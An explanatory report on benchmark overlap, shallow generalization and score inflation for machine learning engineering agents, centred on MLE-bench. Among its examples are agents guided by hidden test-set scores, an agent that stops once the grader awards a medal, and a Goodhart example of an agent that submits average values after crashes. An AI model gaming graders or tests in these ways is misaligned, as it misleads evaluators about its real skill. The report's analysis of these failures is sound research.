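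Researchers measured this overlap for Olmo 3, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. They calculated embeddings for a 1% sample of the pretraining text and for all the later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They then found the training examples closest to each test item and used a Gemini model to judge whether these were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, so it isn't surprising that a large collection of code contains others like it.

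Measured overlap depends heavily on how many candidates are checked. For 28% of CodeForces problems, the single closest match was a duplicate, and the figure rose to 76% when the researchers checked the closest 100 in each of five datasets. Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, partly because the judge missed 30% of CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that weren't duplicates. Even a 1% error rate would produce at least one false match among 100 candidates 63% of the time, if the errors were independent. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many mistakes, but the true figures could still be lower than reported.

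Standard filters removed very few of the duplicates. The 13-gram rule caught 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters the team tried, including reconstructions of ones used by OpenAI and Anthropic, together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. High embedding similarity was a much better guide, since between 60% and 85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. Embeddings are useful for choosing which pairs a judge should read, but relying on a threshold alone would misclassify many pairs.

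The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a test of logical reasoning, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. For puzzles with grids of 4×4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. The Olmo team had reported scores on this test and has since fixed the error. The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase. They found no copies in the data for an earlier training stage, which had raised the score from 18% to 28.4%.

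### What training on duplicates does to scores

To measure the effect of overlap, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned the 7B version of Olmo 3 on exact copies or rewritten versions of the items in one half, then tested it on the original items in both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked reasoning for the training examples. One of the benchmarks, MuSR, consists of long murder mysteries in which the model must identify the killer. For the rewritten versions, the researchers generated new stories from the same clues.

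| Training examples | MuSR, seen / unseen | ZebraLogic, seen / unseen | MBPP, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% / 87.3% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 86–88% / 86–88% | 28–39% / 28–37% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| Close in embedding, not duplicates | 68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

MuSR is the clearest example of shallow generalization. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on mysteries whose clues the model had never seen, so memorized answers can't explain the gain. On True Detective, another set of mysteries, accuracy stayed at about 28%. This is only weak evidence against transfer, because random guessing would score about 24%, and the test may be too hard for a model of this size to show improvement.

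The ZebraLogic results don't fit the same pattern. Exact copies helped on both halves, but altered duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their worked solutions too different from the test. Many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

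Training on exact copies of MBPP items mostly improved accuracy on those items, while training on duplicates helped about equally with seen and unseen items. Duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. By the paper's definition, this isn't shallow generalization. The duplicates contained new solutions to simple programming problems, and practice on these seems to have helped beyond MBPP.

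Examples that were merely close in embedding helped little on MuSR and MBPP and hurt performance on ZebraLogic, so a shared topic is evidently not enough to produce the gains. Embedding similarity is therefore a risky measure of overlap, since two training sets that are about as similar to the test by this measure could have very different effects.

Another experiment used fewer duplicates. About 40% of the top 0.1% of matches for an MBPP item were duplicates, which implies roughly 4 duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples. The team applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. They trained Olmo 3 and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on unseen mysteries was 10 to 11 points higher than with clean data.

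Part of Olmo 3's 11-point difference arose because the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The amount of duplicate data is also realistic only for each test item, not in total. Murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set, while Olmo 3's real data contained no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows what would happen if a developer's data covered MuSR as heavily as Olmo 3's data covers simple Python exercises.

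None of these experiments involved agents or RL environments, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. In machine learning engineering, shallow generalization would mean that training an agent on some MLE-bench contests improved its performance on the others but not on, say, fixing a company's faulty forecasting system. The *MLExpert* results described earlier suggest that this isn't inevitable, though that model was trained on more than contests.

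### A structural measure for machine learning tasks

A structural measure would compare what an agent has to do in two tasks, whatever their subject or wording. *EnvSched* (2026) uses a version of this to choose which training tasks to run. A language model lists the operations a task requires, the order in which they depend on one another, and how they relate to the reward. To compare environments, the software removes the names of tools, fields and entities, and the target values.

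Developers who generate training tasks often already have labels that could be used to measure overlap. Ivison and colleagues build each task from nine features, including its domain, required skills, programming language, length and type of grader. Hu and colleagues label each of their tasks on 19 features. Both teams use the labels to make training varied, but they could also label a test's tasks the same way and count the combinations of features that appear in both sets.

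For Kaggle-style tasks, five features would be a reasonable start: data type, metric, submission format, time limit and winning method. Each gets a similarity sₖ between 0 and 1 and a weight wₖ, and the weights add up to 1:

$$S(a, b) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(a, b)$$

The invented figures below compare the contest about atoms with two possible training tasks. The time-limit score is the shorter limit divided by the longer one, and the winning-method score is the Jaccard similarity between the main techniques in the best solutions.

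| Feature | Forces between machine parts | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | 1 (positions in space) | 0.5 (a different kind of table) |
| Metric | 1 | 0 |
| Submission format | 1 | 1 |
| Time limit | 0.08 (2 hours against 24) | 1 (both 24 hours) |
| Winning method | 0.67 (2 techniques of 3) | 0.25 (1 technique of 4) |
| Overall, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.55 |

With equal weights, the house prices task looks fairly similar to the atoms task, mainly because both allow a day and require a table of predictions. If the winning method has a weight of 0.6 and the other features 0.1 each, the scores become 0.71 and 0.40. Submission format should probably have a low weight when comparing two Kaggle contests, since nearly all of them share it, and a higher weight when comparing a contest with ordinary engineering work.

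The winning method is likely to be the most informative feature and the hardest to label. Winners of old contests often describe their solutions, but nobody knows the best approach to a new task. An evaluator could run several agents on the new task and record what the successful ones did, but current agents may not find the best method.

### Does structural similarity predict gains?

The weights should be based on evidence, and a useful measure would predict which test tasks a model improves on after a given course of training. *RISED* (2026) describes a test of this kind for a different measure, which compares environments by profiles of rubric scores. The paper trained a model in a simulated online shop and tracked its rewards there and in three other environments for up to 500 training steps. It then checked whether rewards improved more in environments with more similar profiles.

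For machine learning tasks, researchers could train copies of one model on different sets of contests, with the same number of tasks and the same computing budget. If Δᵢⱼ is the gain on test task j after training on set i, they could fit

$$\Delta_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_{ij} + \beta_2 T_{ij} + \beta_3 B_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here S is the structural similarity between the training set and the test task, T is their text or embedding similarity, and B is the model's score on the task before training. The equation includes B because a model has little room to improve on a task it already does well. The structural measure is worth including if β₁ is clearly above zero and the equation also predicts the gains from training sets that weren't used to fit it.

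This would be expensive. Twelve training sets and the 22 Lite competitions would give 264 gains, but these would come from only twelve training runs, so they would be much weaker evidence than 264 independent results. Contest scores would also be a better measure than medals, because a small improvement often doesn't change the medal.

An overlap measure that passed would show where practice raises scores, but not whether the higher scores reflect broader skill. Checking that would also require an audit test of work outside contests. High structural similarity would be a warning of shallow generalization if the training sets closest to the test produced the largest contest gains but no improvement on the audit test. If scores on both tests rose together, the similarity would be a sign of well-chosen practice.

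## Does competition-style training make agents reuse stock recipes?

If one kind of solution scores well in many contests, training on contests will make an agent more likely to use it. The agent might then rely on a stock recipe, a standard solution that it applies to many problems with little regard for how they differ. For tabular data, the recipe might be to fill in missing values, fit a few hundred decision trees and average several runs. This may be enough to win a medal even if the agent never works out what the data mean.

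*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a Google system for Kaggle-style tasks, reports that in one contest about materials, the model Gemini 2.0 Flash loaded the main table but ignored separate files that described each material's geometry. When the researchers added a step that looks for unused data, the error fell by about 5%.

### How a threshold can favour the safe choice

Suppose an agent can approach a contest in two ways. It can use a stock recipe that always beats 70% of human entrants, or it can study the data and build something specific to it, which beats 98% of entrants half the time and 50% the other half. A threshold reward is 1 for beating at least 60% of entrants and 0 otherwise. A rank-based reward, like the one in MLE-Dojo, equals the share of entrants beaten.

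| Approach | Average threshold reward | Average rank-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stock recipe | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Exploration | 0.5 | 0.74 |

The threshold reward strongly favours the recipe, and the rank-based reward slightly favours exploration. With GRPO, a group containing two attempts of each kind would produce these advantages:

| Attempt | Advantage, threshold reward | Advantage, rank-based reward |
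|---|---|---|
| Stock recipe | +0.58 | −0.12 |
| Stock recipe | +0.58 | −0.12 |
| Exploration that succeeds | +0.58 | +1.52 |
| Exploration that fails | −1.73 | −1.29 |

Under the threshold reward, an outstanding solution earns no more than the recipe, and a failed experiment earns much less. After enough updates, all four attempts may use the recipe. They then earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training on this contest does nothing to move the agent back towards exploration. Training on other contests reinforces the recipe further, because it can earn a reward hundreds of times, while a discovery about one dataset earns a reward only once.

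Which strategy earns more depends on the threshold and on how badly failed exploration scores. If passing required beating 90% of entrants, the recipe would never pass and exploration would earn more. If failed exploration always crashed and beat nobody, exploration's average rank-based reward would fall to 0.49, and both types of reward would favour the recipe. Meta's stepped reward for SandMLE, which has a threshold for each medal, falls between the single-threshold and rank-based types. A developer can discourage the recipe by setting thresholds above what standard methods reach, though SandMLE's gold-only reward did not help small models.

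### Signs of convergence in finished agents

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) built five research tasks from prominent 2025 conference papers. It kept each paper's data, baseline methods and scoring scripts, removed the paper's new method, and asked agents to beat the baselines. One task was on continual learning, in which a model must learn new categories without forgetting old ones. In more than 20 runs, every agent followed the same template of adding small trainable parts to an existing model (a technique called LoRA) and penalizing changes to weights that mattered for earlier categories. The agents gave their methods different names, such as CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, which made the methods look more varied than they were. The prompt strongly encouraged agents to search the literature for ideas, but they rarely did.

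Some of this convergence may be sensible. The paper behind the continual-learning task also used LoRA. In a task on explaining predictions about time series, four of the agents' five methods were variants of Integrated Gradients, and so was the method in the original paper. A comparison with 20 human teams would help show whether the agents' ideas were unusually alike.

The same tendency appears in newer agents with far more computing power. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 that spent 104 hours training a small base model to do six kinds of task. Within the first hour, all four chose the same public collection of worked reasoning as their main data source. It supplied 76% to 87% of the public examples in each agent's first training set. Of the 447 datasets available, the agents looked at 43 and used 27. None of them compared the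 main source with another under equal conditions.

At hour 36, one agent noticed that the whole team depended on this collection and trained a new version of the model on other data. It scored about 55 when the team's best scored about 62, so the agent dropped it. A second alternative was dropped too. The comparisons were uneven because each alternative had one round of experiments, while the main approach had already had many.

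Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) measured diversity more systematically in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their Claude Opus 4.8 agents devised 1,601 training methods to correct ten faults in small models. Of the methods for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of those for power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

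Chen and colleagues also sorted the methods for each fault into seven to ten families and tracked the mix over time. If *p*ᵢ is the share of methods in family *i* and *K* is the number of families, the evenness of the mix is its Shannon entropy divided by the maximum possible:

$$E = -\frac{1}{\log_2 K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Evenness is 1 if the agents use every family equally and 0 if they use only one. Averaged over the ten faults, evenness stayed near 0.5 and fell slightly during a run. With eight families, 0.5 corresponds to using about 2.8 of them equally.

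These agents' most common method differed between faults, so they did not apply one recipe everywhere. For two faults, they switched to preference optimization about halfway through, once it performed better.

### Rival explanations

None of these studies isolates the effect of competition-style training. They observed finished models, which may have practised on many Kaggle-style tasks or few, and did not compare them with versions that had no such practice.

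Pretraining could produce the same habits. Nam and colleagues saw language models propose logistic regression, a simple and long-established technique, for a contest about toxic comments. Agents using the AIDE scaffold mostly chose ResNet, a 2015 design, for image contests. The researchers suggest that models favour methods familiar from pretraining, so their agent, MLE-STAR, searches the web for newer methods before it starts. It won medals in 37% of image contests and AIDE in 26%, but MLE-STAR also refined and combined its solutions differently.

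The preference for ResNet is probably out of date. Most of these experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and by August 2026 *ScienceFlow* had reached a medal rate of 70.2% across all 75 MLE-bench competitions. But pretraining could still lead newer models to favour whatever is now most familiar. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence in their experiment to the dominant literature on each fault.

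Agents in the same experiment also see much of the same material. In ResearchGym, the baseline code supplied with a task often influenced which approach an agent settled on. Chen and colleagues' agents read the same literature survey and could see each other's results. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites evidence that groups of agents can settle on an idea too early because of how they interact. Interaction is a weaker explanation for the first choice of data in Athanor, because those agents did not begin writing notes for one another until almost 16 hours in. But they could read each other's files before then, and they shared a model, tools and starter code.

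The way a system prompts a model for ideas may matter too. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports that the idea-generating stages of automated research systems produced the most feasible proposals in its comparison. Proposals from one of these systems, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, were also the least original. A prompt designed to lead to a working experiment may encourage safe ideas regardless of the model's training.

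Developers can at least partly change this narrowness. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted a method only if a judge model gave it a high enough novelty score. The winning method's score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Experienced human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41, so by this measure the agents' winning methods were no more conventional than people's ideas even without the novelty requirement.

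### The missing experiment

To find out what competition-style training does, researchers could start with four copies of one model and treat each differently:

1. The first copy gets no further training.
2. The second trains on Kaggle-style tasks with a threshold reward.
3. The third trains on the same tasks with a rank-based reward.
4. The fourth gets the same amount of reinforcement learning on something unrelated, such as mathematics.

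The experiment includes the fourth copy because any reinforcement learning might narrow the range of ideas a model tries. All four copies would attempt the same new contests many times, using the same scaffold and without seeing earlier attempts. Researchers should compare only working solutions, since unfinished programs could make the untrained copy look more inventive than it is.

They would also need to measure diversity in two ways. Suppose three agents enter four contests, each of which suits a different method:

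| Agent's behaviour | Entropy within each contest | Entropy across all contests |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one method everywhere | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Uses the best-suited method in each contest | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Tries all four methods equally in each contest | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The entropy of an agent's choices within each contest doesn't distinguish an agent that reuses a stock recipe from one that chooses well, so entropy should also be measured across contests. If competition-style training encourages stock recipes, both measures should fall, and by more than they do after training on mathematics. Some contests should also include something a stock recipe would miss, such as essential measurements in a second file, to test whether training makes an agent less likely to look for it.

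Two experiments with small open models come close to testing this. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B before and after training meant to make its research proposals more creative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the spread of its ideas over seven research paradigms rose from 0.738 to 0.943, or about 1.4 more paradigms in effective use. Training can therefore broaden a model's ideas, but whether it does probably depends on what the training rewards.

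The second is the adviser described earlier, which Zhang and colleagues trained on Kaggle tasks. If anything, its shift towards suggesting new features is evidence against the worry, because useful features depend on the particular data. But its reward had no medal threshold. Sorting all its suggestions from before and after training into types would be a simple first test of whether they became less varied.

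### Does a wider search give better results?

Convergence matters more if varied ideas improve results, and *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) found that they do on MLE-bench. Agents with higher scores tended to have more diverse ideas, and in a controlled experiment that varied diversity, more of it led to better performance.

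Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, reached a similar conclusion in a study that dates from 2025, but their follow-up did not confirm it. Both studies ask agents to improve existing research code over 100 steps. Each version of the code becomes an embedding **e**ₜ, and diversity is the average distance of the *n* valid versions from their centre:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert \mathbf{e}_t - \bar{\mathbf{e}} \rVert$$

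In the 2025 study, diversity was associated with better results on five of eight tasks, counting any result with a p-value below 0.15 rather than the usual 0.05. The agents also differed in their scaffolds and language models. Claude Code had by far the lowest diversity, but on average it stopped after 7% of its allotted steps, which could explain both its low diversity and its weak results.

In the follow-up, Zou and colleagues ran six agents on 18 tasks, all with GPT-5.4 and the same code editor. Over 324 runs, the correlation with improvement was 0.09 for diversity (p = 0.091) and 0.01 for the number of distinct kinds of solution per valid step (p = 0.82). This is a fairer comparison of agents, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from diversity, because the calculation pools all the tasks. Typical improvements ranged from about 0.01 on one task to 0.9 on another, and differences that large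 could obscure a modest link within each task.

Variety may help mainly when the obvious changes don't work. The follow-up's simplest agent, which keeps a change only if it raises the score, averaged an improvement of 0.192. That nearly matched the best agent, which keeps several lines of work open and averaged 0.193. The simple agent ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped and sixth on tasks where they seldom did. Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks after seeing the results, so this pattern is tentative. They also built an agent that starts with the simple method and widens its search when progress stalls, and it averaged 0.208.

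Better ideas also have limited value if an agent can't carry them out. When Garikaparthi and colleagues told an agent the central idea of the method missing from the continual-learning task, the agent implemented it faithfully but reached only 78.5% accuracy, below the 86.8% scored by the baseline it was supposed to beat.

### Standard methods as a starting point

Good engineers also often try a strong standard method first. It takes little time, helps expose errors in the data, and sets a score for more ambitious methods to beat. If the result is good enough, they can move on to the next problem.

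The Athanor agents combined known techniques to raise their small model's score on the six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. The work cost about $11,800. Most of the gain came on the first day, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues think the early choice of data helps explain why progress then slowed.

An agent can follow a standard recipe and still pay close attention to the problem. One of the four agents examined its model's unfinished answers and found that 331 of the 351 in programming were stuck repeating the same text. This happened when the model always chose the most likely next word, as it did on five of the six tests. Ordinary GRPO did not help because it trains the model on randomly sampled answers, which rarely got stuck. The agent rewrote the training program so that about a quarter of the training answers were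 generated by choosing the most likely next word. With this change and a new set of training problems, the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3, and the other three agents adopted the change within hours.

The ResearchGym agents settled on an approach early and then made small changes to it, even though only one of 15 main runs beat the baseline. Competition-style training would do the most harm if it taught agents to keep adjusting a recipe after the results showed it wasn't working.

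## What happens to a benchmark once developers train toward it?

Training toward a benchmark can change what its scores mean as well as how agents behave. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four ways this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). In each, people pursue a goal through a proxy that is easier to measure. Here the goal is machine learning engineering skill and the proxy is a benchmark score.

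| Mechanism | Why the score misleads | Benchmark example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A score is partly luck, so picking the highest score also picks the luckiest | A developer tests 20 versions of a model and announces the best result |
| Extremal | The score follows skill in the usual range but not at the extreme | At the top of a leaderboard, tiny differences in accuracy decide who gets a medal |
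| Causal | Skill normally raises the score, but raising the score some other way does nothing for skill | An agent learns to submit a file of average values after every crash |
| Adversarial | People with goals of their own exploit the measure | A team that wants first place lets its agent see scores on the hidden test set |

*MLE-World* (2026) describes an extreme case from one MLE-bench contest, which involves spotting cacti in aerial photographs. Because 150 human teams share a perfect score of 1.0, a gold medal requires exactly 1.0. A submission that scores 0.99996 beats 87.7% of entrants but wins no medal.

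### Choosing the best of many

The regressional mechanism needs no bad intent and is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model. Their true medal rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version scores about 69.3%. Its expected true medal rate is

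$$60 + \frac{3^2}{3^2 + 4^2}\,(69.3 - 60) \approx 63.4$$

The announced score overstates the winner's skill by about 6 points. Choosing by score still helps, since the winner's actual skill is 63.4%, compared with 60% for the average version.

If all the luck came from differences between runs, averaging three runs of each version would cut the overstatement to about 2.6 points. But some versions may also happen to suit these particular contests, and removing that advantage would require new contests rather than more runs.

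### MLE-bench from 16.9% to 76%

MLE-bench shows how quickly scores can rise on a test that many teams try to beat. These are some of the results on all 75 competitions:

| Date | System | Language model | Time and hardware | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 hours, one A10 | 16.9% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 hours, one V100 | 35.1% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24 hours, two RTX 4090s | 56.4% |
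| March 2026 | AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 hours, one A100 | 63.1% |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 hours, up to two GPUs | 70.2% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 hours, one A100 | 70.7% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | The same | 48 hours, one A100 | 76.0% |

The last two results come from *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Within the standard 24 hours, Pro² Agent ties with AIBuildAI-2, a successor to AIBuildAI. The 76.0% is the highest rate reported on the full benchmark by a system that did not use feedback from the hidden test set. Each figure for Pro² Agent comes from a single run.

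The ranking of systems depends on the measure. Pro² Agent wins more medals than an earlier system, MARS+, but wins gold in fewer contests (25.3% against 33.8%). *MLE-World* found a sharper reversal on 17 contests, where one agent won gold twice as often as another, but the other submitted valid files more often and on average beat 10 percentage points more of the human entrants.

### What explains the rise

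No experiment divides the increase among its possible causes. The nearest thing is a set of comparisons that each change one or two conditions:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better language model | R&D-Agent with o1-preview for 24 hours, then with GPT-5 for 12 | 22.4% → 35.1% |
| More hardware | ScienceFlow with one GPU (an estimate from its records), then with up to two | 63.6% → 70.2% |
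| More time | Pro² Agent with 24 hours, then with 48 | 70.7% → 76.0% |
| Web search | An agent's first solution without search, then with it (Lite split) | 12.1% → 28.8% |
| Training on similar tasks | MLExpert's 35B model before and after training (Lite split) | 38% → 73% |

These gains come from different systems and sets of contests, so they can't be added together. The R&D-Agent comparison suggests that better models matter a great deal, because the medal rate rose even though the agent had half the time on the same type of GPU. The scaffold may also have improved in the four months between the two entries.

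Extra time has raised scores from the beginning. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per contest instead of 24, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. They also note that agents often have newer technology than the human entrants had. An agent using a recent pretrained model in an old image contest may beat people who had no such model, so some of the rise may reflect the age of the leaderboards.

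Web search seems to help less as an agent keeps working. In the experiment by Chen, Peng and colleagues, search more than doubled the share of first solutions that won a medal. After five versions, the agent with search had won medals in 36.4% of contests and the one without it in 30.3%, a gap that could be due to chance.

Elaborate scaffolds may help less than their designers hope. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) compared four specialised scaffolds with a single session of an ordinary coding agent on 30 of the contests, using the same models, hardware and 24-hour limit. With the open model GLM 5.2, the plain session won medals in 62.5% of contests and the best specialised scaffold in 47.1%. A specialised scaffold did better only with the smallest model, and that lead was within the margin of error. Letting the model run code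 and read files, instead of asking it for a finished program, helped most.

The largest gain in the table came from training on similar tasks, but that result is for a small open model. Such training could also explain gains by leading models, though their developers rarely publish their training tasks. One hint is that Brilliantov and colleagues found that preview versions of DeepSeek V4 gained almost nothing from being able to run code, while the final versions clearly benefited. They hypothesize that extra training as coding agents made the difference. Even if they are right, that training may have been general programming practice with few Kaggle-style tasks.

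### The leaderboard dispute

The causes are hard to separate partly because entries on the public leaderboard follow different rules. In 2026, the benchmark's maintainers moved two entries to a separate list because they had used feedback from the hidden test set. One of them, Disarray, had a medal rate of 77.8%. A participant in the benchmark's GitHub repository then went through the published code and papers for every entry and objected that the main list wasn't a fair comparison either:

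- Hardware ranged from one V100 to two H100s, which the participant estimated to be up to seven times as fast.
- Run times ranged from 12 to 36 hours.
- Some agents searched the web during the contest, and others came with a knowledge base that recommended models for the benchmark's tasks. Teams did not have to disclose either.
- Only 15 of the 28 entries had published enough code for outsiders to check whether they used test scores.

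The participant also alleged that another team on the main list guided its agent with test scores, although that team had said it used only separate validation data. The paper on a third system, Kapso, discloses that its agent stops as soon as the official grader awards a medal. The participant argued that the maintainers were punishing teams for honesty, since an entry with no published code counted as compliant. The proposed solution was a single list with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback.

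The columns are a good idea, and most of them would record things that Chan and colleagues had asked developers to report from the start. A single list is harder to defend, because a faster GPU helps an agent build better models, while test-set feedback gives it information that no engineer has before a model goes into use. Brilliantov and colleagues measured part of this advantage on 14 harder contests. Choosing submissions by their hidden test scores instead of the agent's own validation scores raised the medal rate by 2 to 20 points, depending on how they set up the agent.

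*Praxist* (2026) avoids the problem by running every system in its comparison on the same pool of hardware and leaving out the public leaderboard.

The leaderboard also makes the benchmark hard to repair. MLE-bench's maintainers had documented faults in four contests but put off fixing them, because a fix would invalidate existing entries. Brilliantov and colleagues corrected all four. Three of the contests leaked answers. In the fourth, the contest about atoms described earlier, Kaggle supplies the atoms' positions for both training and test molecules, but the benchmark's preparation script left out the test ones, so agents had to predict the magnetic interaction without knowing where the atoms were.

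### How many tests must a developer train on?

Some benchmarks combine many tests into one ranking, and a developer may need to train on only a few of them to reach the top. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem in social choice theory, the study of voting rules. Each test is a voter that ranks the models, and training on a test is like bribing that voter to rank one model higher.

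Suppose model A scores 70 on each of five tests, while model B scores 20 on the first and 65 on the others, for an average of 56. If B's developer trains on the first test until B scores 100, B's average rises to 72, above A's 70. If models were ranked by how many tests they won, B would still lose four to one, and its developer would have to train on three tests to put B ahead.

In general, under an average score, the number of tests needed is the smallest *k* for which

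$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)} \ge m\,\Delta$$

where *m* is the number of tests, Δ is the model's gap to the leader's average, and *G*₍₁₎, *G*₍₂₎ and so on are the possible gains on each test, largest first.

Gordienko and colleagues calculated this number for every model on two leaderboards. The table shows the result for the median model:

| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
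|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Match or beat each rival on at least half the tests | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate (average share of models matched or beaten) | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is the hardest rule to manipulate, because a large gain on one test counts for no more than a narrow win. Finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is also NP-hard under this rule, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but this offers little protection in practice because ordinary software found exact answers for both leaderboards. A drawback of mean win rate is that adding or removing other models can change the order of two models whose own scores haven't changed.

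The analysis assumes that training on a test produces a perfect score and never harms performance elsewhere, both of which favour the developer. It also assumes that training on one test leaves scores on the others unchanged, which works against the developer. In the experiments on equal practice described earlier, training older models on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks greatly raised their MMLU scores. A developer who trains on a common format may therefore raise a model's scores on many tests at once, and the numbers in the table may overstate how much work that takes.

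The medal rate is an average in which each contest counts as 0 or 1. Under the same assumptions, a system with 53 medals could tie with one that has 57 by training on four contests in which it would otherwise win no medal.

### Why tuning on the test set did little harm

An experiment with image and text models seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately used test data to choose between models, which breaks a basic rule of machine learning. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with random settings, such as different learning rates, then picked one version by its score on validation data and one by its score on the test. They did 30 runs for each of eight designs on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

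Choosing by test score raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a test of recognising paraphrases. On CIFAR-10, both selection methods picked the same version in nearly half the runs. The ranking of the eight designs stayed the same on three benchmarks, and two adjacent designs swapped places on each of the other two. The top design stayed the same on all five.

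This is reassuring about modest tuning, but there are good reasons not to extend it to training on whole families of similar tasks. Fregonara and colleagues tuned all the models the same way, so every score rose by a similar amount. They accept that a model tuned on the test has an advantage over one that isn't. AI developers don't coordinate their training, so one may use hundreds of Kaggle-style tasks while another uses none.

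Picking from 30 finished models also has very little effect on what any of them has learned, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test data as a check, accuracy rose to between 98.9% and 100%. Practice on similar tasks falls between picking a finished model and training on the test data, and the small models in the Kaggle experiments gained far more than 1.6 points from it.

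The two kinds of gain also behave differently on new data. The advantage from tuning on CIFAR-10 disappeared on CIFAR-10.1, a new set of similar images, which suggests it was mostly luck with particular examples. Practice with Kaggle-style tasks also helps on new contests, so testing on new contests can't show how much of that gain is useful outside them.

### Renewing a benchmark

Private tasks mainly protect against cheating and memorization. If only the evaluator has the grader, a team can't use test scores to guide its agent. The evaluator then has to run every agent itself, and one attempt at all 75 contests takes 1,800 GPU-hours.

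Memorized code doesn't seem to explain much of the recent progress on MLE-bench. Brilliantov and colleagues compared their agent's programs with 1,350 public solutions, and none of the 924,750 pairs was similar enough to suggest copying. An agent could still have memorized a winning strategy and written new code for it. Keeping a test private doesn't prevent agents from practicing its format, because developers can imitate the format from the test's public description.

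Fresh tasks have similar benefits and limits. They also address a kind of luck that repeated runs don't, because a version of a system that happened to suit the old contests has no such advantage on new ones. Chan and colleagues suggested adding new Kaggle competitions regularly. Numbering the benchmark's versions would make this easier, because old results could stand while new entries used repaired and recent contests. To compare systems across benchmark versions, someone would have to rerun several of the old systems on the new version.

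It makes sense to retire a benchmark when it no longer separates the systems people want to compare. The 22 Lite contests have reached that point for the best agents. In the results collected by *ScienceFlow*, six entries have the same Lite medal rate, 80.3%, while their rates on the full benchmark range from 61.3% to 70.2%. The Lite split is still useful for research on small models, which start with much lower scores.

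Only one of these remedies, using several dissimilar tests, directly addresses practice with a format. Pro² Agent shares the best 24-hour result on MLE-bench but does less well on PostTrainBench, where an agent has to choose data and a method for improving a small language model. It averaged 30.7, compared with 41.8 for Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and 51.1 for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the same small models. The comparison with Fable 5 is uneven because Pro² Agent had 24 hours on an A100 and Fable 5 had 10 hours on the faster H100.

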